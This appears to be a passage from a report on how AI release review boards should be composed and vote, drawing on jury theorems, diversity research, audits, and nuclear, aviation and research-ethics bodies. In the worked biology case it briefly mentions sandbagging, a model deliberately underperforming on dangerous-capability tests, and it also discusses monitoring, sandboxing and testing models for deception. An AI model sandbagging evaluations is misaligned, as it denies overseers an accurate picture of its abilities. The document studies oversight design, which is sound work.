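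*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Seven members with *r* = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 7/4 = 1.75 independent members. Doubling the board to 14 raises the equivalent only to 1.87, and no board with that correlation can exceed 2. Keeping seven members but reducing *r* to 0.2 raises it to 3.2. A company would gain more by replacing some members with people who make different mistakes than by adding members who make similar ones.

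An AI release board probably has a high *r*. Members who trained in the same few laboratories learned from the same incidents and use similar tests, so they are likely to overlook the same dangers. If they also prepare by reading the same slides, any error in the slides reaches all of them. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, for instance, would have misled every member who relied on the score. But nobody has published a measurement of *r* for such a board, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

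Lowering *r* can also lower members' competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension. Members judge better after studying good evidence, but if they all study the same evidence, they tend to make the same mistakes when it is misleading. A board could keep some independence by asking a few members to read raw test runs before they see the slides, and by having everyone write down a provisional judgement before the discussion.

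The effective-number formula applies to averaged estimates and is only a rough guide to votes. For example, suppose seven members are each right 70 per cent of the time. In half their cases they all rely on the same slide and vote the same way, and in the other half they judge independently. The correlation between any two votes is again 0.5, so the formula gives an effective number of 1.75. But the majority is right 79 per cent of the time, which is about as good as three independent members. Adding more members could raise this to at most 85 per cent, because they would rely on the same slide in half the cases too.

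### Whose vote should count for more?

If some members judge better than others, equal votes waste part of what the board knows. In 1982, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for independent voters choosing between two options that are equally likely to be correct and equally costly to get wrong. A member who is right with probability *p* should have a vote of weight:

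*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With natural logarithms, a member who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, and one who does no better than chance gets zero. On a board with one 90 per cent member and four 60 per cent members, the most accurate member should prevail even if the other four disagree, because their weights total only 1.62. This board is right 90 per cent of the time with weighted votes, compared with 79 per cent under a simple majority.

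A board rarely knows how accurate its members are, because nobody can mark most of their past votes right or wrong. Exercises with known answers would help, but it would take many of them. If a member gets 16 out of 20 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, and the proper weight for her vote could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.8.

A member can be expert in one part of a release decision and a beginner in another, so a board that weights its members' judgments would also have to set the weights separately for each finding. Correlated errors complicate the weighting further, because two members who always agree should together get little more weight than either would alone.

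### Majority, unanimity and veto

The voting rule determines how a board divides its errors between false approvals and false holds. Suppose five members vote independently, and each votes to hold 80 per cent of unacceptable releases and to approve 80 per cent of acceptable ones. Under majority rule, the board would approve about 6 per cent of unacceptable releases and hold about 6 per cent of acceptable ones. If any member can veto a release, which is the same as requiring unanimous approval, the board would approve about 0.03 per cent of unacceptable releases but hold about 67 per cent of acceptable ones. A company could instead give a veto to one named member, such as the head of security, and decide by majority otherwise.

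| Votes needed for approval | Unacceptable releases approved | Acceptable releases held |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Three of five, including one named member | 3.6% | 22% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false approvals but blocks two-thirds of acceptable releases. The named veto is a poor trade-off here because it blocks nearly as many acceptable releases as the four-of-five rule but approves more than five times as many unacceptable ones. A veto makes more sense when its holder judges much more accurately than the other members. If the named member were right 95 per cent of the time, the board would approve 0.9 per cent of unacceptable releases and block 7.6 per cent of acceptable ones.

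The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common unacceptable releases are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed releases are unacceptable. For every 1,000 proposals, a simple majority would produce about 3 false approvals and 55 false holds, while the four-of-five rule would produce about 0.3 false approvals and 250 false holds. Of the three rules without a named veto, a simple majority causes the least expected harm if a false approval is less than 76 times as bad as a false hold. Four of five is best from 76 to about 1,200 times, and unanimity is best above that.

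Correlated errors remove most of the protection of a strict rule. If the five members vote alike in half their cases, as in the example of the shared slide, a unanimity rule lets through 10 per cent of unacceptable releases, compared with 0.03 per cent if they vote independently. A simple majority rule lets through 13 per cent, so the vetoes add little, because members are usually wrong at the same time.

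Members may also vote differently when the voting rule changes. If approval must be unanimous, one member's vote affects the outcome only when everyone else has voted to approve. A member with doubts may therefore approve, reasoning that she is probably mistaken if all her colleagues are satisfied. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that this reasoning can lead juries to convict more innocent people under unanimity than under majority rule. On a release board, the equivalent mistake is a false approval.

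These calculations assume that the panel decides by vote. When the chair has the final say on the recommendation, as on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the other members can improve it only by persuading the chair.

### Can a diverse group beat a group of the best?

Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a company seeking the strongest possible board can be wrong to appoint the candidates with the highest test scores, because they may all approach the problem in the same way.

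Hong and Page simulated a search for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" was a program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that far ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps led to one. In a group, the next program started where the last one had stopped, and the group finished when no member could find a higher value.

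When programs could take steps of up to 12 points, ten chosen at random reached an average value of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten that did best alone. The best programs tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places. But the programs differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The gap between an experienced evaluator and a director who has never seen a test run is probably much larger.

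Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no single program always finds the highest point, that some program in the pool can improve on any lower point, and that one program is the best. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the top performers from a much larger random draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated, because it lacked a condition about ties, and trivial once corrected. To show that it was trivial, she gave the example of rolling a die to pick from a pool of six programs. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick each program at least once, and the theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six together find the highest point. With 10,000 rolls, the best fifty picks will almost certainly all be copies of the best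 program, which get stuck wherever one copy would. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with copies of one member. Thompson concluded that it has no bearing on hiring, because an employer can't hire fifty copies of the same applicant.

Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's simulation but disputed their interpretation. She built groups with the highest possible score on their measure of diversity, and these groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She therefore credited the original result to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

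Other researchers have since defended parts of the original claim. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer argues that diversity does explain the random groups' success, and that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds value in her discussion of randomness. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues ran the contest on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time.

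Grim and colleagues also found the most important limit on the result, which is that groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups when skill carries over from one problem to another. In the original model, the values on the ring were random, so a program that did well on one ring was no more likely to do well on the next, and the "best" programs were just the luckiest. The researchers allowed skill to carry over by giving neighbouring points similar values.

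Some of a release board's work resembles the smoother rings. An engineer who has found broken tests in one evaluation is more likely than a novice to find them in the next, so a board shouldn't choose its technical members at random. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found ability more important than diversity for difficult technical problems, and diversity more important for estimating quantities. A board does both kinds of work when it checks a test and then estimates the risk.

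The simulations also assume that members agree on what counts as an improvement. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, point out that people with very different perspectives may disagree about this. They kept the assumption but added miscommunication between the programs. Diverse groups still tended to do better, although the size of their advantage depended on the problem and on how the members worked together.

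Hong and Page's models still offer an explanation of how diversity can help. A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, so a new member's value depends on what she can find that the others would miss. This applies best to the search for flaws, because once a member finds a faulty test, the others can check it. It applies less well to deciding how much residual risk is acceptable, because members may disagree even after seeing the same facts. A company can't use the simulations to decide how much ability to give up for diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, concludes that they provide no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

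### What only one member knows

In these simulations, each program passes on everything it finds, but people in meetings often don't share everything they know. Suppose all four members of a board know the same three reassuring facts about a model, and each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. If the facts are equally important, each member arrives with three reasons to approve and one to hold. If they pooled what they knew, they would have three reasons to approve and four to hold. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see the right answer alone.

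The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus began this line of research in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best choice given all the information. When every student had all the information, more than 80 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did. The students could have pooled what they knew, but they mostly discussed what they all knew already.

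A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned a larger share of the information all members had than of the information only some members had, a difference of about two standard deviations. When finding the right answer required members to combine this unshared information (a "hidden profile"), groups were about eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared information made better decisions.

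This pattern has several causes. If four people know a fact, any of them can mention it, but if only one does, she has to think of it and decide to speak. Other members can confirm a shared fact, which makes it seem more reliable. Members also tend to defend the view they brought to the meeting, so they may discount a new fact even after hearing it. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, therefore argue that groups need to pay attention to how intensively and with what bias members discuss information and process what they hear.

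The problem is most serious for a board with a wide mix of expertise, because its members have more to tell one another. Everyone on a release board sees the same slides, but a biologist might be the only member who knows that a supposedly difficult laboratory step has become easy, or an engineer the only one who remembers a monitor that failed in a similar case.

Groups appear to share more information when everyone is told who knows what. In 1995, Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about a different suspect. The groups discussed more of these clues when the researchers publicly identified who knew most about each suspect, probably because this gave the others a reason to ask and the experts a reason to speak. Privately telling members about their own expertise did not have the same effect.

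A chair could announce at the start who has read the raw test runs, who has built a similar safeguard and who knows the relevant biology, then ask each of them for something that isn't in the slides. This would take a few minutes. It is uncertain how much it would improve a release decision, because these experiments mostly used students with little at stake. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the shared information pointed to the wrong answer, and nobody knows how often that happens on a release board.

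### What happened in 16,795 factory audits

Direct evidence on the mix of a review team comes from inspections of factories that supply large brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors usually worked alone or in pairs, checking for breaches of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages and fire safety. They recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

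The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, which removed the effect of any lasting differences between factories. They also allowed for the year, the number of auditors, whether the visit was a follow-up, and how many times the company had already audited the factory. Earlier audits mattered because factories may fix problems after each visit. The average number of violations fell from 9.1 in the first audit to 6.6 in the second.

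| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The longest-serving member had six years at the company instead of two | About 0.6 more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course in auditing skills | 0.14 more |
| A member had a graduate degree | No detectable difference |
| All-female team instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
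| Mixed team instead of all-male | 0.43 more |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | About 0.6 fewer |

Each additional year of experience helped less than the one before, and after about six years more experience made little difference. Seven additional training courses were associated with roughly one more recorded violation. The courses taught practical skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll, which may be why they mattered when graduate degrees did not. Mixed teams recorded slightly more violations than all-female teams, but the difference could be due to chance.

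Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may look again at the problems they found last time, or grow friendly with the managers. This seems to conflict with the Microsoft study of code review, in which people who had already reviewed a file made more useful comments. But a programmer usually welcomes a comment that prevents a fault, while a factory manager may lose business over a violation. A team releasing a model is like both in some ways, since it may want to know about faults but not want to miss its launch date.

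Short and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 10,648 audits by teams of at least two people, the cases most like a board. The effects of earlier visits and of training shrank by about a third and were no longer statistically significant. These two effects also lost significance when the researchers left out each factory's first audit. The effects of experience and of having women on the team remained significant in both checks.

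The gender results may depend on the kind of work the auditors did. Many of the factories made clothes or electronics, industries in which most workers are women, and auditors told the researchers that female workers spoke more openly to female auditors. Members of a release board mostly read documents and question colleagues, so this advantage may not carry over. The researchers also consider explanations that might apply more widely, such as differences in how closely men and women follow rules, but they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

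The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, not by how bad it expected a factory to be. This makes the comparisons more convincing, although the assignments were not random. The researchers looked for signs that stronger auditors went to worse factories and found none, but they could not rule out other hidden differences.

Nobody knew how many violations each factory really had, so a higher count may not mean a better audit. An auditor who recorded more violations may have noticed more, but may also have applied the rules more strictly or made more mistakes. Short and colleagues cite earlier research on government inspectors in which newcomers recorded every small breach because they lacked the confidence to judge which ones mattered. On a release board, the same habit would produce more objections and probably more false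 holds.

The count also gives a trivial violation, such as an unmarked aisle, the same weight as a deadly one, such as a blocked exit. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan burned down weeks after auditors certified that it met a respected labour standard. The fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. If those auditors had recorded a dozen minor faults and missed the exits, their report would have looked thorough by this measure. A company could be misled in the same way if it judged its release board by the number of flaws the board found.

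## Which kinds of expertise need a vote, and which can be called in?

A release decision involves at least five judgements, and experience that helps a member with one may be useless for another. A company has to decide which judgements need a voting member with the right background and which the board can make after consulting an adviser.

| Judgement | What a member has to work out | Most useful experience | Seat or adviser? |
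|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tests draw out the model's real ability? | Whether a low score reflects the model or a fault in the test | Having recently run evaluations | Seat |
| Does the ability enable harm? | Whether the model removes an obstacle that now stops most attackers | Domain expertise, such as biology | Seat for dangers that most releases raise, adviser for the rest |
| Do the safeguards and security hold? | How much effort it would take to get round them or steal the model | Building or attacking such defences | Seat |
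| Can the model's behaviour be trusted? | Whether it would still behave well with a real chance to do harm | Testing recent models for deception | Seat |
| Is the residual risk acceptable? | Whether the benefits justify the danger that remains, and who would bear it | Governing risk, and knowing the people affected | Seat, including for non-specialists |

The last column depends partly on how often a question comes up. A company that tests every major model for biological dangers needs a biologist at almost every review.

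Whether an expert needs a vote also depends on whether the other members would notice that they needed help. A faulty test can produce a low score that looks normal, so a board without an evaluation engineer may see no reason to call one. But anyone can see that a question about nuclear weapons calls for a weapons specialist. OpenAI points out that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It would therefore need the government's help no matter who sat on its board.

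The expertise a board needs most may change as a model moves towards release. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI says that during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, it depends more on monitoring and sandboxing (confining the model to an isolated computer system). As the model gains wider access, its good behaviour matters more. A security engineer may therefore be most useful at the first review, and someone who studies deceptive behaviour at the last.

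### A model near the biological threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers a model that gives novices enough help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, to create a known biological threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. Suppose a company adopts this threshold and tests its new model on 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. It has set a warning level of 60 correct answers, and the model gets 54.

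The evaluation engineer on the board reads the answers and finds that the model refused ten questions. It got 54 of the other 90 right, which is 60 per cent, so it might have reached the warning level if it had tried them all. She asks for another run with a version of the model that almost never refuses. She also asks whether the model might have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If testers can't overcome that problem, OpenAI falls back on a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. But the engineer can't tell whether 60 correct answers would bring a novice any closer to a weapon.

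A biologist can see that some questions matter much more than others. OpenAI's tests follow the making of a weapon through five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and a model could do badly on four of them but still solve the problem that defeats most novices. A biologist can also interpret distinctions that sound trivial to an outsider. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" as an example of its lowest tier of danger. It places a model in the next tier if the model's help resembles a conversation with an expert and leads to successful troubleshooting. Someone who has trained students in a laboratory is well placed to distinguish these two kinds of help.

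The same biologist might accept the score of 54 as he would a student's exam mark, without suspecting that refusals had lowered it. He may also have forgotten what beginners find difficult, or know little about the particular organism.

The security engineer is more concerned with who could get at the model. Thieves who copied its weights could train away its refusals and use it without monitoring, so she asks how many employees can reach the weights and whether copying them takes a second person's approval. To assess the risk from paying customers, she can use measures OpenAI suggests, such as how many accounts a tester can open without detection and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered way round the refusals. She may miss a customer who obtains the dangerous step through a series of innocent-looking questions, because it takes a biologist to recognise that the answers together provide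 it.

A director with no technical background can ask who chose 60 as the warning level, when they chose it, and who would be harmed if they were wrong. She can also challenge managers' likely argument that a rival already sells an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in that situation only if it confirms the facts rigorously, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and remains more protective than the rival. The director can check for the public acknowledgement herself. But she has no way to discover the ten refusals if her summary reads "54, below the warning level".

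In this case, the engineer's finding would probably settle the first question, because OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. The board would then concentrate on the safeguards. The biologist would matter more if the model had scored 40 and those 40 answers included the crucial step. Without him, the board could wrongly approve that model, or wrongly hold back one that scored 75 by reciting textbook knowledge that helps nobody build a weapon.

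### Borrowing an expert

A company can't put a specialist in every danger on its review board, so the board will have to consult some experts who aren't members. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can consult domain experts who know little about AI, but it doesn't have to, and OpenAI treats their opinions as only one part of the evidence.

Outside advisers can be more specialised than any permanent member, and they may have no stake in the launch. They can also make a company more cautious. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August, based on "expert assessments" and internal test results, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. To judge how much weight those assessments deserved, an outsider would need to know who the experts were, whether they worked for OpenAI, and whether any of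 them disagreed.

An adviser answers the question the board asks, which may be the wrong one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, recounts a disaster of this kind. In 1937, an American drug company developed a liquid form of a common medicine for strep throat. Its control laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates. The laboratory may have done these checks well, but nobody tested whether the liquid was poisonous until doctors reported deaths. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

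A release board could make a similar mistake by asking a biologist whether a model's answers are accurate. The biologist might truthfully reply that many contain errors, when the board needed to know whether a novice could succeed despite them. The board would do better to show advisers the raw answers and ask them what else it should have asked. A member who knows some biology would be more likely to ask the right question from the start.

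The choice of adviser can also determine what advice the board receives. Suppose a release is dangerous and each of three biologists independently has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the company consults all three and passes on only the most reassuring opinion, the board has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, chance of receiving a wrong one. The board, not the operating team, should therefore choose its advisers, and it should see every opinion the company commissions.

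Congress limited the President's choice of experts for the board that reviews the handling of nuclear waste. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* provision, the President appoints the 11 members from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences, which had to nominate at least 22 people for the first board. An AI company could similarly ask a scientific academy for a list of advisers and choose only from that list. It could still pick the most lenient person on the list, but not someone more lenient from outside it.

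Disagreement between advisers is harder to handle. One biologist might argue that the model makes little difference because novices fail at practical technique. Another might reply that good troubleshooting advice helps them learn it. A board without a biologist may choose a middle position or side with the more confident speaker. A member with a background in biology might see that the company could test who is right by asking novices to attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model.

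### Rules in research ethics, nuclear power and aviation

In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) decide whether research on human subjects may go ahead. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, and at least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns. At least one must have no other connection with the institution, either personally or through immediate family. The rule does not bar one person from being both the non-scientist and the outsider.

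If a board often reviews research on vulnerable people, such as children or prisoners, the institution must consider appointing someone with experience working with them. An AI company could do the same for a model it expects many children to use.

An IRB can invite specialists to help with questions beyond its competence, but they can't vote. Similarly, members with a conflict of interest may provide information the board requests but can't otherwise take part in reviewing the project. Both rules let the board learn from someone without giving that person a say in the decision.

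The drawback of withholding the vote is that the person who best understands a danger can't vote against a board that has misunderstood her. The regulation deals with this partly by requiring the members themselves to have enough experience and expertise for the research their institution commonly conducts. Advisers are meant to fill the remaining gaps.

Under the IRB rules, OpenAI's SAG would need at least one outside member, because it consists of company leaders.

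A company that copied these rules would have to define their terms. *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*, addressed to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), notes that two federal offices interpreted "scientist" and "non-scientist" differently even though their regulations were worded essentially the same. An AI company would have the same difficulty classifying, for example, a lawyer who had spent ten years working for AI developers. She couldn't run an evaluation, but she might share the engineers' assumptions about which dangers are realistic.

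Nuclear safety committees have far more technical knowledge among their permanent members. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *ACRS Membership*, the members' expertise includes nuclear engineering, risk assessment, chemistry, severe accidents, metallurgy, digital control systems and the management of operating facilities. The committee hires consultants for specific issues. Members serve four-year terms, normally up to three, so one person can review many reactor designs.

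Companies that run nuclear plants also have safety review boards, which draw on senior people from inside and outside the company. One expert listed by Holtec International, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, had managed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania and directed its operations, maintenance and engineering. He later became vice-president of nuclear oversight at the power company Exelon, and then vice-president of the Three Mile Island plant. Someone with that career can question most departments about their own work, but may share the industry's blind spots.

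An AI company could sensibly copy the range of disciplines on these nuclear committees. Requiring a minimum number of years of experience would make less sense, because methods of testing AI change quickly. An engineer who ran evaluations last month may be more useful than one with ten years' experience who stopped running them in 2024.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new aircraft design through a process called type certification. Its type certification boards bring together agency staff from fields such as engineering, flight testing and manufacturing to resolve major problems. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar process for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power:

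1. The regulator authorises training after examining the developer's plans, its predictions of the model's abilities and its security.
2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
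4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and continued safety.

Under this scheme, experts would have the most influence in the second step. If the requirements left out a route to a biological weapon, a careful reviewer could check every requirement and still approve a dangerous model. The proposal describes writing a complete list of requirements, and designing reliable experiments for it, as major challenges. Until somebody solves them, a release board can't replace expert judgement with a check against requirements.

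*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation by citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That count excludes the 346 people killed in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. In January 2025, a collision near Washington between an airliner and an army helicopter killed another 67. Flying is still very safe, but pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews all contribute to that, so the safety record can't show whether a particular mix of people on a certification board helps.

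The research ethics regulation is no better as evidence on this point, because it sets minimum requirements without citing any measured effect on decisions. The case for copying these rules therefore depends on the reasons for them.

### Members who are not specialists

The main argument for giving non-specialists a vote is that deciding what risk is acceptable involves values as well as facts. Two members could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to thousands of deaths and would speed up the search for new medicines, but still disagree about whether to release it. Expertise in biology or computer science does not settle that disagreement. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) include the acceptable level of risk among the normative questions that make assessing AI difficult. They add that AI companies are often detached from the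 people their systems affect most.

This argument shows that technical staff have no special claim to decide the question alone. It doesn't follow that non-specialists have better values than engineers, or that one retired judge can speak for the public. A member from outside the company may also be freer to give full weight to harm to strangers, since her career doesn't depend on the launch.

Non-specialists may also ask basic questions that experts have stopped asking, such as why the company believes a test resembles real life. Schuett and colleagues think diverse perspectives make a board more likely to identify unprecedented risks. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

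The usual objection to giving non-specialists a vote is that they will defer to whoever sounds most knowledgeable. If two non-specialists on a five-member board always follow the chief engineer, she controls three votes and can decide every case. The board then looks more varied than it is, and the company may cite its outside members as evidence of independent scrutiny.

A board can reduce non-specialists' deference to specialists by having them submit written questions before the meeting and giving them an adviser who does not report to the operating team. It also has to make sure they take part. American regulations, for example, require a majority of an IRB's members, including at least one non-scientist, to be present for a vote at a full meeting.

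Another remedy is to hold two votes. Members with the relevant experience would decide whether a test was sound, and the whole board would decide whether the residual risk was acceptable. This wouldn't completely separate facts from values, because when the evidence is unclear, choosing a safety margin partly means judging which mistake would be worse. Non-specialists should therefore be able to question the technical findings before they vote on the risk.

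### Voting rights, and two boards that collapsed

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an AI ethics board into five choices about its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They say a board could let every member vote on everything, let some members vote only on certain matters, or give outside experts a temporary vote on an issue they know well.

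Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content on Facebook and Instagram, already limits votes on a subcommittee's business to that subcommittee's members. A release board could use the same arrangement for its technical findings.

Temporary votes are riskier because whoever invites the experts can change the result. If a board opposes a release by four votes to three, adding two experts who favour it would make the vote five to four in favour. The research ethics rule avoids this by denying invited specialists a vote. A company that wanted invited experts to vote would need to choose them before anyone knew how the members were leaning.

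A board can also call in its own company's engineers. Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting someone from the technical safety team to help interpret an outside audit, and report that Microsoft's AI ethics committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups. These engineers can explain details that an outside specialist would take weeks to learn, but they may be explaining a colleague's work, which could bias their account.

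A board can fail because staff object to its members, however good its voting rules are. In 2019, Google announced an eight-person advisory council on AI that was due to meet four times a year. Google employees organised petitions to remove two controversial members. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council one week after announcing it, before its members' expertise could make any difference.

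Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments are particularly important and that companies should often use a separate committee to make them. Such a committee might have anticipated the reaction to Google's choices. It would need some independence from managers, who could otherwise use it to approve people they had already picked.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, lasted about three years. Its 11 members met officially twice a year and stayed in contact with the company between meetings. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. In 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine members resigned, which effectively ended the board.

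Neither case shows which mix of expertise works best. Google's council closed before it had reviewed anything, and Axon's board members could not assess the school drones before the announcement. Both were outside advisory bodies, with less access to company information than a board of senior staff would have. But the Axon case does show the limits of advice that a company can choose not to seek. The members could not stop the announcement, and their strongest remaining response was to resign publicly. Axon later created a new council, which comments on a limited number of its products.

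## What do rotations and secondments from operating teams achieve?

An engineer who leaves an operating team to join a release review board starts to lose the current knowledge that made her useful, but if she stays in the team, she keeps the deadlines and loyalties that can bias her. Organisations in other fields have tried to manage this in four main ways, which involve moving people between operating work and review or limiting how long a reviewer stays in post.

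| Arrangement | What it adds | What it costs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment into review: an engineer serves a term as a reviewer, then goes back | Current knowledge on the board, and safety knowledge in the team she returns to | An engineer's time, and the training of each new reviewer | She will soon work for people she is judging |
| Refresher posting: a permanent reviewer works in an operating team for some months | Up-to-date skills | Her time on the board | She can't fairly review what she has just helped to build |
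| Fixed term: a standing member leaves after a set period | A fresh look at old assumptions | Memory of earlier decisions | Executives can use reappointment to reward lenient members |
| Resident assessor: a reviewer works inside an operating team permanently | Early sight of problems, and colleagues' trust | Distance from the team's assumptions and deadlines | Nobody may see all the risks together |

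### Nuclear plants that lend each other reviewers

American nuclear operators often second staff into review. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to judge their plants against standards that often go beyond legal requirements. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), it has about 375 staff, about 70 of them on loan for 18 to 24 months. Loaned and liaison staff make up roughly a third of its technical staff. INPO also expected the industry to supply about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

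A full review takes a team of about 18 to 25 experts. They observe routine work, watch operators handle simulated emergencies and compare what they see with INPO's standards. A smaller team visits between full reviews, so each plant gets a visit about every two years. INPO gives the plant an overall score and briefs the utility's chief executive. The results affect what the company pays for insurance, and plants receive their grades at a conference of utility chief executives, according to Oil & Gas Journal.

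The visiting team may also give the chief executive comments that INPO describes as "often intuitive", so that the company can act before a problem affects performance. This gives experienced people a regular way to report hunches to the chief executive. A similar channel would have been useful to OpenAI's testers when they sensed that GPT-4o's manner was slightly off.

INPO's permanent staff preserve its institutional memory, while the people on loan bring current knowledge. An eight-member release board with the same mix would have two or three members on loan and five or six who serve longer. INPO also requires at least two of its directors to have recent experience directly supervising a nuclear plant. None of the AI companies' frameworks described earlier sets a comparable requirement for directors.

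The industry's record has improved since the 1980s, when a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* gives later figures of about 91 per cent and, for the average reactor, no automatic shutdowns. But researchers can't tell from these gains how much the loaned reviewers helped, because INPO also accredits training and circulates lessons from accidents, and the government regulates the same plants. Every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

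INPO reports that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years, and that the industry is struggling to cut serious equipment and operating failures to half their 2021 level.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio illustrates a weakness of review by peers. In 1994, the NRC compared its overall assessment of the plant with INPO's and found them "in substantial agreement". In March 2002, staff at the plant discovered that a leak had caused extensive corrosion on the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

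The reviewers' 1994 assessments may have been right at the time. But according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force later concluded that the regulator, the plant's owner and the wider industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. Only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987. Reviewers on loan from other plants know current practice, but they may have learned to overlook the same rare dangers as the people they review.

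AI companies would find it hard to set up industry-wide staff loans like INPO's. Nuclear operators lend staff partly because an accident at one plant affects every operator, and they agree not to use INPO's information for competitive advantage. AI companies also suffer from one another's accidents, but they compete directly for customers and researchers, and an engineer on loan to a rival would see that company's most valuable secrets.

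A single company could lend engineers between its own teams more easily. For example, an engineer who builds coding tools could serve on the board and review the safeguards against biological misuse. She would have current knowledge, as INPO's peer reviewers do, but she would be less independent than they are because she would work for the same company as the people she reviewed and probably own shares in it.

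### Six months in Google's reliability teams

Google's Mission Control programme lends product developers to its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. Google had about 2,000 site reliability engineers in 2016, according to *Adventures in SRE-land* (Newson, 2016), which Newson wrote at the start of his own six-month rotation. The programme aims to increase the number of engineers who understand how to build and run a highly reliable service.

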